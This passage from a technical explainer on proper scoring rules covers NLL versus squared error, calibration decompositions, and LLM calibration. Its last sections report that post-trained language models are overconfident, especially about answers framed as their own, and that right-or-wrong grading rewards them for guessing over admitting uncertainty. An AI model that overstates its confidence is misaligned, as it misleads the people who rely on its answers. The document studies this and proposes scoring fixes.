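The remaining premise is that training reaches the minimum. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the step depends on the slope of the loss, so training can take much longer with one loss than with another that has the same minimum.

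In a two-class network, the last layer produces a number z, and the sigmoid function, q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns it into a probability. If the label is 1, the slopes with respect to z are

NLL: q − 1

Squared error: 2(q − 1) × q(1 − q)

The factor q(1 − q) is the slope of the sigmoid. NLL's weight of 1/(q(1 − q)) cancels this factor, while squared error's constant weight leaves it in place.

| Output q when the label is 1 | Slope under NLL | Slope under squared error |
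|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.999 | −0.002 |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.162 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.018 |

Squared error barely moves a confidently wrong output, such as 0.001 when the label is always 1. If the logit z moves continuously at a speed equal to the slope of the loss, the output takes about 8 units of time to climb from 0.001 to 0.5 under NLL and about 511 under squared error.

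*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) uses this kind of case to argue that squared error is unsuitable for two-class networks, partly because its penalty has an upper limit. The Brier score can still recover the true probabilities despite that limit. The more serious difficulty is that combining squared error with a sigmoid slows learning.

Squared error's disadvantage grows with the number of classes. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear softmax model that learns K classes, some much more common than others, from clearly separated inputs. The untrained model gives every class a probability of 1/K. The time needed to learn a class with frequency π is proportional to (ln K)/π under NLL and to K/π under squared error. For 1,000 classes, ln K is about 7, so squared error is on the order of 100 times slower.

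Under either loss, the model learns common classes first. If training ends early, its predictions for rare classes therefore stay close to their initial values, even though the predictions for every class would be correct at the minimum of the loss.

Tsiolis and colleagues tested the NLL prediction on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, resampled to make some classes rare. The more frequent classes were learned first, as predicted, but learning time rose a little faster than the theory predicts, roughly as (ln K)/π to the power 1.17.

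Without softmax, squared error applied directly to the raw outputs takes time proportional to 1/π per class, which is faster than NLL with softmax, and the error then shrinks exponentially. Tsiolis and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the raw outputs needn't form a distribution and so have no NLL. The speed of squared error thus depends on the link, the function from raw outputs to probabilities. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) points to a body of theory that treats the proper loss and the link as separate choices.

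### Squared error in practice

In 2020 almost every classifier used NLL, and Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, asked whether there was good evidence for this habit. They trained the same networks with both losses on 28 tasks in language, speech recognition and vision. Squared error did as well or better on 22. Most gaps were small, often well under one percentage point, but some were larger. Switching from NLL to squared error raised one network's accuracy from 69.4% to 73.2% on a small set of paraphrase questions and lowered another's from 77.0% to 74.6% on ImageNet.

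The comparison is now mostly of historical interest, because the networks are old and it measured accuracy or error rate, which give little information about the predicted probabilities. Hui and Belkin stopped training when accuracy on held-out data stopped improving, and accuracy isn't a strictly proper scoring rule. They also removed softmax, which they found hindered training with squared error, and raised the learning rate.

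For tasks with 42 or more classes, they also changed the loss. With 1,000 classes, they set the target for the correct class to 30 instead of 1 and multiplied its squared error by 15. The expected loss for a class with probability p is then lowest at an output of 450p/(1 + 14p). This output still rises with p, so the most probable class has the highest output and accuracy doesn't suffer. But dividing the outputs by 30 doesn't recover the probabilities. A class with a probability of 0.1 gets an output of 18.75, which would give 0.625.

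*Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) later compared the two losses in networks with more weights than they needed, using a penalty on large weights. Squared error gave similar accuracy and more reliable probabilities. On artificial data, it came closest to the true distribution in the region with the fewest training points.

One possible reason is that softmax never outputs exactly 1, so a network that memorises its labels under NLL can always lower its loss by enlarging its weights, which makes it more confident. Squared error on raw outputs, however, reaches 0 at finite weights. *Fit without fear* (2021) makes the related point that NLL leads away from solutions that fit the training data exactly and so makes the mathematical analysis harder.

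Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023), in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, combined the two losses by adding to NLL the average square of the raw outputs for the incorrect classes. They report better accuracy and more reliable probabilities than with either loss alone. But the combination isn't a proper loss. For two classes and a true probability of 0.9, its expected value is lowest at a predicted probability of about 0.725. If the input fully determines the label, as it nearly does in many image collections, the extra term leaves the best probability at 1. On such data the term probably works as regularisation, counteracting the overconfidence that comes from finite data. On the hundred patients, with enough training, the combined loss would give the wrong answer.

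Shao and colleagues compared three strictly proper scores for training language models on translation and summarisation. The Brier score sums over every possible outcome, which is infeasible for whole texts, so they applied each score to one token at a time. Among networks trained from scratch, those trained with the logarithmic score learned fastest and performed best, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score. The researchers suspect that the logarithmic score benefits from larger gradients early in training and from settings that earlier work had tuned for it.

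Using the Brier score only for the last stretch of training changed the order. On English-to-German translation, a network trained throughout on NLL scored 27.61 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and one that switched to the Brier score scored 28.01. The switch helped more in adapting LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to follow instructions, raising its BLEU score by more than 3 points on average over four translation tasks.

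During this final stage, the Brier score and the translations, as measured by BLEU, improved while the logarithmic score fell sharply. The Brier and logarithmic scores therefore rank the earlier and later versions of a real model in opposite orders. BLEU doesn't measure probabilities, so we can't use it to determine which version was closer to the true distribution.

In ordinary training the two losses usually agree. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, needed a substitute for NLL because their model predicts several tokens at once as a list of numbers and never computes a probability. The Brier score works because samples are enough to estimate it. Draw two samples from the model, count 1 for each that matches the real token, and subtract 1 if the samples match each other. The average of this count is 1 minus the Brier score. When they compared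 a score of this kind with NLL at successive stages of training, the relation was almost a straight line, with a correlation of −0.966. (It is negative because a higher count is better.)

### Five proper rewards for one model

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of proper score matters. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, to forecast yes-or-no news events, such as whether an official would announce a policy by a given date. They compared five strictly proper scores as rewards, keeping the data and training settings the same. Turtel, Wilczewski and their coauthor Skotheim work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software built the questions.

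The questions concern events between July 2024 and January 2026, with 7,076 used for training and 965 for testing. The model read news from before a cutoff date, reasoned in words and stated a probability. For each training question it produced eight answers, and the algorithm made those with above-average rewards more likely. A common version of this algorithm also divides the eight rewards by their spread. Turtel and colleagues left out that step because the spread depends on the sampled forecasts and the outcome, so dividing by it can undo propriety, as the divisor in a skill score can.

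Two of the rewards come from the beta family. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to decision thresholds around 0.125, and Beta(8,8) to thresholds around 0.5. The table shows the results on the test questions, pooled over five answers per question. The calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, with the forecasts sorted into ten bins. Lower is better in every column.

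| Reward in training | Squared error | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 |

Training with each reward improved on the original model. For comparison, always forecasting 0.285, the share of test events that happened, would give a squared error of 0.204. The models trained on the logarithmic and Brier rewards each scored best on the measure they were trained on, as expected of limited models. But their squared errors differ by only 0.0005, while training lowered the squared error by about 0.02.

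Each row comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier conditions with three random seeds each, and the ranking on squared error reversed. The average squared error was 0.1651 with the logarithmic reward and 0.1662 with the Brier reward, and individual runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. The logarithmic reward also gave better average NLL (0.5126 against 0.5242) and calibration error (0.043 against 0.066). A statistical model of the errors suggested that the Brier-trained forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained ones had less bias and less random noise. That difference persisted across the seeds.

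The poor result for Beta(8,8) is easier to explain, although it too rests on one run. Only 27% of the training events happened, so many good forecasts are low. The Beta(8,8) weight is roughly 110,000 times smaller at a threshold of 0.05 than at 0.5. Forecasts of 0.02 and 0.08 therefore get almost the same reward, and a few hundred training steps provide little signal for correcting low probabilities.

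The runs differed in computation as well as reward, because the Beta(8,8) model wrote about 2,700 tokens per answer and the spherical one about 360. Turtel and colleagues didn't tune the settings separately for each reward, and they studied one model and one kind of question.

A safeguard against infinite penalties can affect propriety. Turtel and colleagues clipped forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring. An honest forecast still earns the highest expected reward, but all forecasts below 0.001 tie. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that a slightly different safeguard can favor dishonest forecasts. If the floor of 0.001 applies only to the probability of the outcome that occurred, a forecaster who claims certainty gets full credit when right and a limited penalty when wrong. For an event with a probability of 0.0005, the expected penalty is 0.0035 for a forecast of 0 and 0.0040 for the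 honest forecast. A forecast of 0 has the lower expected penalty for every event with a probability below about 0.0027.

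## Calibration and the parts of an expected score

Nobody knows the true probability that an official will announce a policy by a given date, so researchers can't compare a news forecast with it. Instead they check whether the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given probability v happen a fraction v of the time, for every v that the forecaster uses. The true conditional distribution always passes this check, because, for example, 30% of the inputs with a true probability of 0.3 have the label, but much cruder forecasts can pass it too.

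### Two groups of patients

Suppose two groups of patients are equally common, and the chance of illness is 0.9 in group A and 0.1 in group B. A model that outputs 0.5 for everyone is calibrated, since half of all patients are ill. Its expected squared error, in the two-class form, is 0.25, while the true probabilities score 0.09. A model that outputs 0.8 for group A and 0.2 for group B isn't calibrated, and neither is one that outputs 1 and 0, but both have an expected squared error of 0.10, far below the calibrated model's 0.25.

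Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that the conditional probability of an outcome is calibrated whatever information it is based on. In the covered coin example, Ann says 0.5, Cara says 0.8 for the face she thinks she saw, and Ben is certain. All three are calibrated, but their expected squared errors are 0.25, 0.16 and 0. Conversely, a calibrated forecast is the true conditional probability of the outcome given the forecast alone. Calibration depends only on how outputs relate to labels, not on the inputs.

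### Uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration

To find out what else an expected score contains, sort the cases by their forecast, and let c be the share of label 1 among the cases with forecast f. By the decomposition of squared error, the expected penalty on these cases is c(1 − c) + (f − c)². Over all cases, the average of c is the overall share of label 1, the base rate b. The average of c(1 − c) is therefore b(1 − b) minus the variance of c, and so

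expected squared error = b(1 − b) − average of (c − b)² + average of (f − c)²

The term b(1 − b) is the uncertainty, the expected score of a forecaster who always announces the base rate. The term (c − b)² is the resolution, which lowers the score and is large when the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes. The last term is the miscalibration, which meteorologists call "reliability", although a larger value means a less reliable forecast. Murphy published this split for the Brier score in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973).

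| Outputs for A and B | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Expected squared error | Expected NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.362 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.10 | infinite |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 2.083 |

The model in the last row swaps the groups. Its resolution is as high as the true distribution's, because anyone who knew about the swap could recover the true probabilities from its outputs.

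Bröcker extends the split to every strictly proper rule and any number of classes. Among the cases with forecast f, the expected loss is the entropy H(c) plus the regret of f when the labels follow c. A forecaster who always announced b would have an expected loss of H(c) plus the regret of b on the same cases. Over all cases, that forecaster's expected loss is H(b), since the labels as a whole follow b. The average of H(c) is therefore H(b) minus the average regret of b, which gives

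expected loss = H(b) − average regret of b + average regret of f

with both regrets taken against c. Under NLL, the uncertainty for the two groups is 0.693, and the resolution of any forecast that separates them is 0.368. The miscalibration is 0.037 for the outputs 0.8 and 0.2. Bröcker adds that DeGroot and Fienberg had found the two-class version in 1982, and that he learned of it only while preparing his own paper.

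He also shows that one forecaster's resolution is at least as high as another's under every such rule if the first could imitate the second by adding random errors. Ben could imitate Cara by naming the wrong face 20% of the time, but Cara can't imitate Ben. If neither forecaster could imitate the other, the ranking may depend on the rule.

### Information that the outputs lose

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, compare the forecast with the true conditional distribution p(·|x) instead of the base rate. For any proper loss, they obtain

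expected loss = miscalibration + information loss + average of H(p(·|x))

The information loss is the regret from replacing p(·|x) with c, the label frequencies among all cases that share a forecast. Under squared error it equals the variance of the true probability among those cases, averaged over forecasts. For the two groups of patients, the constant forecast 0.5 has a miscalibration of 0, an information loss of 0.16 and a remaining term of 0.09. A calibration measurement detects only the miscalibration. To detect the information loss, we would have to look at the inputs and find that the patients who received 0.5 include some with a chance of 0.9 and others with a chance of 0.1.

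The remaining term depends on what the inputs contain. For the hundred patients, 90 of whom are ill, it is 0.09 before the blood test and 0.05 after it. The 0.04 difference comes from information that the model's input lacked before the test.

Recalibration replaces each output with the label frequency observed for that output in held-out data. It can turn outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.9 and 0.1, but it can't improve a model that outputs 0.5 for everyone. Zhu and Ebert likewise note that statistical correction of weather forecasts can in principle always improve reliability but can't improve resolution.

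Averaging forecasts can also spoil calibration, even when each forecast is calibrated. Suppose two people glimpse the covered coin independently, and each is right 80% of the time. If both think they saw heads, each forecasts 0.8, and the average is also 0.8. But the probability of heads is then 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

### Calibration error in practice

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which Turtel and colleagues reported for their forecasting models. It averages the gap between forecast and observed frequency across bins, weighting each bin by its number of cases. For the two groups, the error is 0 for both the true probabilities and the constant 0.5, and 0.1 for the outputs 0.8 and 0.2.

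The result depends on the bins. With a single bin, even the model that swaps the groups has an error of 0, because its average output and the base rate are both 0.5. Narrow bins hold few cases, so their observed frequencies are uncertain. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

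*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns of a related bias in the three-part split. Computing the split from a sample makes the recalibrated score look better than it is. In the extreme, every case has its own forecast, so each c is 0 or 1, the recalibrated score is 0, and the whole loss counts as miscalibration.

With more than two classes, many researchers check only the probability of the most probable class. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that this is much weaker than calibration of the whole distribution. If winter days are dry, rainy or snowy with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a forecaster always announces (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the forecaster passes the check on dry weather despite swapping the probabilities of rain and snow.

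*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) concludes that calibration metrics should play no role in judging how good a system's probabilities are. It recommends using the expected value of a proper scoring rule instead, and keeping calibration metrics for developers who want to know whether recalibration would help. This is right for choosing between systems on the same data, since a model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated when half the outcomes are positive, even though it can't distinguish one case from another. Calibration error does have one advantage for comparisons across datasets, because a perfect model's calibration error is always 0, while its squared error varies from one dataset to another.

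### When no relabelling helps

A relabelling replaces each output v with some other number wherever v occurs, and recalibration is one example. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that, for every strictly proper loss, a two-class forecast is calibrated exactly when no relabelling lowers its expected loss.

The proof follows from strict propriety. Take the cases with output v, and let c be the share of them with label 1. If c = v, no replacement for v has a lower expected loss on these cases. If c differs from v for outputs that occur with positive probability, replacing each such v with c lowers the expected loss.

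Training can therefore produce calibrated outputs without finding the true distribution. For example, a decision tree divides the inputs into groups and outputs one number per group. If training sets each number to minimise the expected loss, that number is the proportion of the group with label 1, so the tree is calibrated even if the groups are coarse.

Other models can't change their outputs so freely. Logistic regression applies the sigmoid function to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Błasiok and colleagues consider the case of a single input x. Half of the cases have label 0, with x uniformly distributed between −3 and 1, and the rest have label 1, with x uniformly distributed between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 for x below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1.

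The logistic curve with the lowest expected NLL is about 1/(1 + e^(−1.45x)), which rises from 0.19 at x = −1 to 0.81 at x = 1. This curve is miscalibrated, since cases with an output of 0.7 have label 1 only half the time and cases with an output of 0.85 always have it. The logistic family also contains the constant 0.5, which is calibrated but has an expected NLL of 0.693, compared with 0.424 for the miscalibrated curve and 0.347 for the true probabilities. Relabelling the curve's outputs, with those below 0.19 changed to 0, those above 0.81 to 1 and the rest to 0.5, would lower its expected NLL to 0.347, but no logistic curve has that shape.

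Fitting logistic regression by minimising NLL guarantees only that the average output equals the base rate, because the model can adjust its constant term. According to Błasiok and colleagues, the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, made the stronger claim that logistic regression gives calibrated outputs by default because it minimises NLL directly.

### How much relabelling can gain

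Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They allow only smooth relabellings, which change the output v to v + η(v), where the changes to two outputs never differ by more than the outputs themselves do. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared error that such a relabelling achieves. The smooth calibration error is the largest average of (y − f)η(f) over all smooth η with values between −1 and 1, where f is the output and y the label. Their theorem is

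(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

For the upper bound, write out the squared error after relabelling:

average of (y − f − η)² = average of (y − f)² − 2 × average of (y − f)η + average of η²

The last average is never negative, so the reduction is at most twice the average of (y − f)η, which is at most twice the smooth calibration error.

For the lower bound, choose any smooth η and let β be the average of (y − f)η. Relabel with the change βη instead of η, and move any result outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of it, which only brings it closer to the label. The reduction is at least 2β² − β² × (average of η²). Since η lies between −1 and 1, the average of η² is at most 1, so the reduction is at least β². Choosing the η that makes β largest gives the bound.

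The gap is the most that a smooth relabelling of a model's outputs can lower its expected squared error, and it is at least the square of the model's smooth calibration error. If the gap is at most 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is therefore at most 0.01. The bound is exact for a model that always outputs 0.6 for a fair coin, which has a smooth calibration error of 0.1 and a gap of 0.01.

The same bound fails for NLL. If group A receives an output of 1 − ε and group B an output of ε, the smooth calibration error approaches 0.05 as ε shrinks, but the gain from relabelling grows without limit. Błasiok and colleagues therefore relabel the logit, the number that the sigmoid turns into a probability, and allow changes of at most 4 units. When the gap and the smooth calibration error are both redefined for logits, the gap lies between 2 times the square of that error and 4 times the error.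 The redefined error is never smaller than the ordinary one, so a small NLL gap still guarantees good calibration.

### Why a trained network might be calibrated

The theorem may explain why networks far from the true distribution can be calibrated. A few extra layers can compute a smooth relabelling. Błasiok and colleagues argue that if relabelling would noticeably lower the loss, training would probably have found the improvement, or the developers would have added a layer. They also prove a formal version for squared error. Suppose we minimise the expected loss plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity, and any smooth relabelling stays within the family and raises the complexity by at most 1. The gap is then at most λ, since a larger reduction in loss would outweigh the added penalty, and the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. They call the step from this result to real networks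 heuristic.

The explanation holds only if relabelling does not help on new data, but training lowers the loss on the training data. A network that has memorised its training labels is perfectly calibrated on those data, but on new patients it predicts with certainty and, in the earlier example, is wrong 18% of the time.

Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain the history of image classifiers. The small networks of 2005 were well calibrated, but the networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 had been trained to fit small datasets exactly and were overconfident. Later models were trained on datasets so large that their training and test losses are nearly equal. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that recent image models were well calibrated, even on data unlike their training images, and that newer or more accurate networks were not generally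 worse calibrated.

The same study doesn't fit well with an explanation based on data alone, because model size and the amount of pretraining didn't fully account for the differences between families of models, and architecture seemed to matter a great deal. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) casts doubt on the premise that training leaves no easy gains. In a variety of models, the calibration error and the rest of the loss reached their minima at different times, so stopping at the lowest validation loss minimised neither. Stopping where the loss after a simple recalibration was lowest, and then recalibrating, gave a lower test loss, so training had left a gain that relabelling the predictions could achieve.

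*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) provides a sharper test, which is whether a language model is calibrated about the meaning of its answers. (Nakkiran is also a coauthor of the relabelling theorem.) The researchers draw several answers to each question and use another language model to group those that mean the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. To lower its loss by relabelling, the model would have to raise or lower the probability of every phrasing of an answer at once, starting with the first word. It can learn to do this only if it can predict, before it starts answering, which answer it is likely to give.

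This predicts that base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, should be calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence. They need not be when they reason at length first, because the answer then depends on reasoning the model hasn't written yet. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models were reliably calibrated when they gave short answers but not when they reasoned first, although they were trained with the same loss in both cases. Models that had been through further training weren't reliably calibrated in any style of answer. The theory allows calibration in these other cases, so its absence there is weaker evidence for the theory than the calibration of short answers.

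### Language models before and after post-training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a simple version of the argument for pretraining, the first stage of training, which minimises NLL on text. They take all the texts to which the model gives more than some fixed probability, multiply their probabilities by s, and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the expected NLL with respect to s is the total probability that the model gives to these texts minus their true total probability. At a minimum the slope is 0, so the two totals are equal. Kalai and colleagues note that this is a weak requirement, because a model that gives every text the same probability also meets it.

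A calibrated model can still make false statements. If someone's birthday can't be learned from the training text, a calibrated model that has to name a date spreads its probability over the year, and nearly every date it produces is wrong. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and hold conversations. This stage, post-training, no longer minimises NLL on ordinary text, so the theorems don't imply that calibration survives it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change in calibration in six open-weight models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They took the probability of each answer letter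 as the model's confidence. Each arrow in the table leads from the base model to the post-trained model in its chat format. The last column, b(1 − b), is the squared error of someone who states the model's overall accuracy, b, as the confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Squared error | Squared error of constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 → 0.167 | 0.171 → 0.201 | 0.234 → 0.213 |
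| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 → 0.109 | 0.123 → 0.143 | 0.192 → 0.164 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 → 0.242 | 0.171 → 0.246 | 0.219 → 0.197 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 → 0.137 | 0.114 → 0.143 | 0.151 → 0.140 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 → 0.421 | 0.197 → 0.416 | 0.250 → 0.243 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 → 0.245 | 0.142 → 0.245 | 0.197 → 0.190 |

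Every model became more accurate and less calibrated. All six base models beat the constant confidence, so their resolution outweighed their miscalibration. After post-training, four of the six did worse than the constant. A model that was certain of every answer and right 58% of the time would have a calibration error and a squared error of about 0.42, and the smaller Gemma model comes within 0.003 of both. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but these figures fit the top answer alone.)

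Most of the increase in calibration error came from post-training itself, which added 13.1 percentage points on average. The chat format added another 2.7. Part of the format's effect depends on whether the answer seems to come from the model or the user. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answers to a model as either its own or the user's, its average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for those presented as its own, depending on how they asked. Because the answers were identical, at most one of the two averages can match the share that were correct.

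They also asked the models to state a percentage for each option. Even the base models did badly, with calibration errors from 0.17 to 0.52, and the post-trained models in chat format had errors from 0.41 to 0.71. A model that gave 100% for each of the four options would have an error of 0.75. Pretraining on NLL calibrates the probabilities of the next token, but a stated percentage is itself text, and the loss does not score it against whether the answer is correct. Developers can do that by scoring the stated number with a proper rule, as Damani and colleagues did.

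These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the current frontier. The comparison requires a model's base version, which the developers of the strongest systems generally don't release. *BaseCal* (2026) also finds overconfidence after post-training, and uses signals from the base model and the hidden states of the post-trained one to correct it. This can work only if post-training leaves the information about correctness inside the model and distorts mainly the output.

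### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the way developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being correct has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this grading. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit for admitting uncertainty. A developer who picks models by these scores ends up with models that guess.

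The same kind of reward also distorts the model's probabilities. Suppose that a model picks option y with probability q(y), that the option is correct with probability p(y), and that training rewards correct picks with 1 point. The expected reward is the sum of p(y)q(y) over the options, which is the improper linear score that favours certainty. Reinforcement learning on correctness therefore pushes the probabilities towards certainty, even on questions where the model has little information about the answer. But developers combine several methods, so this can't be the only cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that the reward models used in post-training score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct, and that training on human preferences concentrates probability on a single answer.

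Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each test question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being correct is s, the expected score for answering is s − (1 − s)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when s > t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. (The paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2 points, but the formula gives 3.) They recommend building such targets into the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few separate tests for false statements would have little influence by comparison.

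*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes that evaluators report calibration alongside accuracy. A model could meet a calibration target alone by always stating its average accuracy, but this generally wouldn't achieve the best expected score under a strictly proper scoring rule.

Grading with a single target t can't replace such a score, because it reveals only whether the model's confidence is above t. We can instead spread t evenly between 0 and 1 and multiply the points for each question by 1 − t, so that a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model with confidence c answers whenever t is below c, so its average score is (1 − (1 − c)²)/2 if its answer is correct and −c²/2 if it is wrong. Apart from the factor of one half, this is the reward Damani and colleagues used, correctness plus a Brier term.
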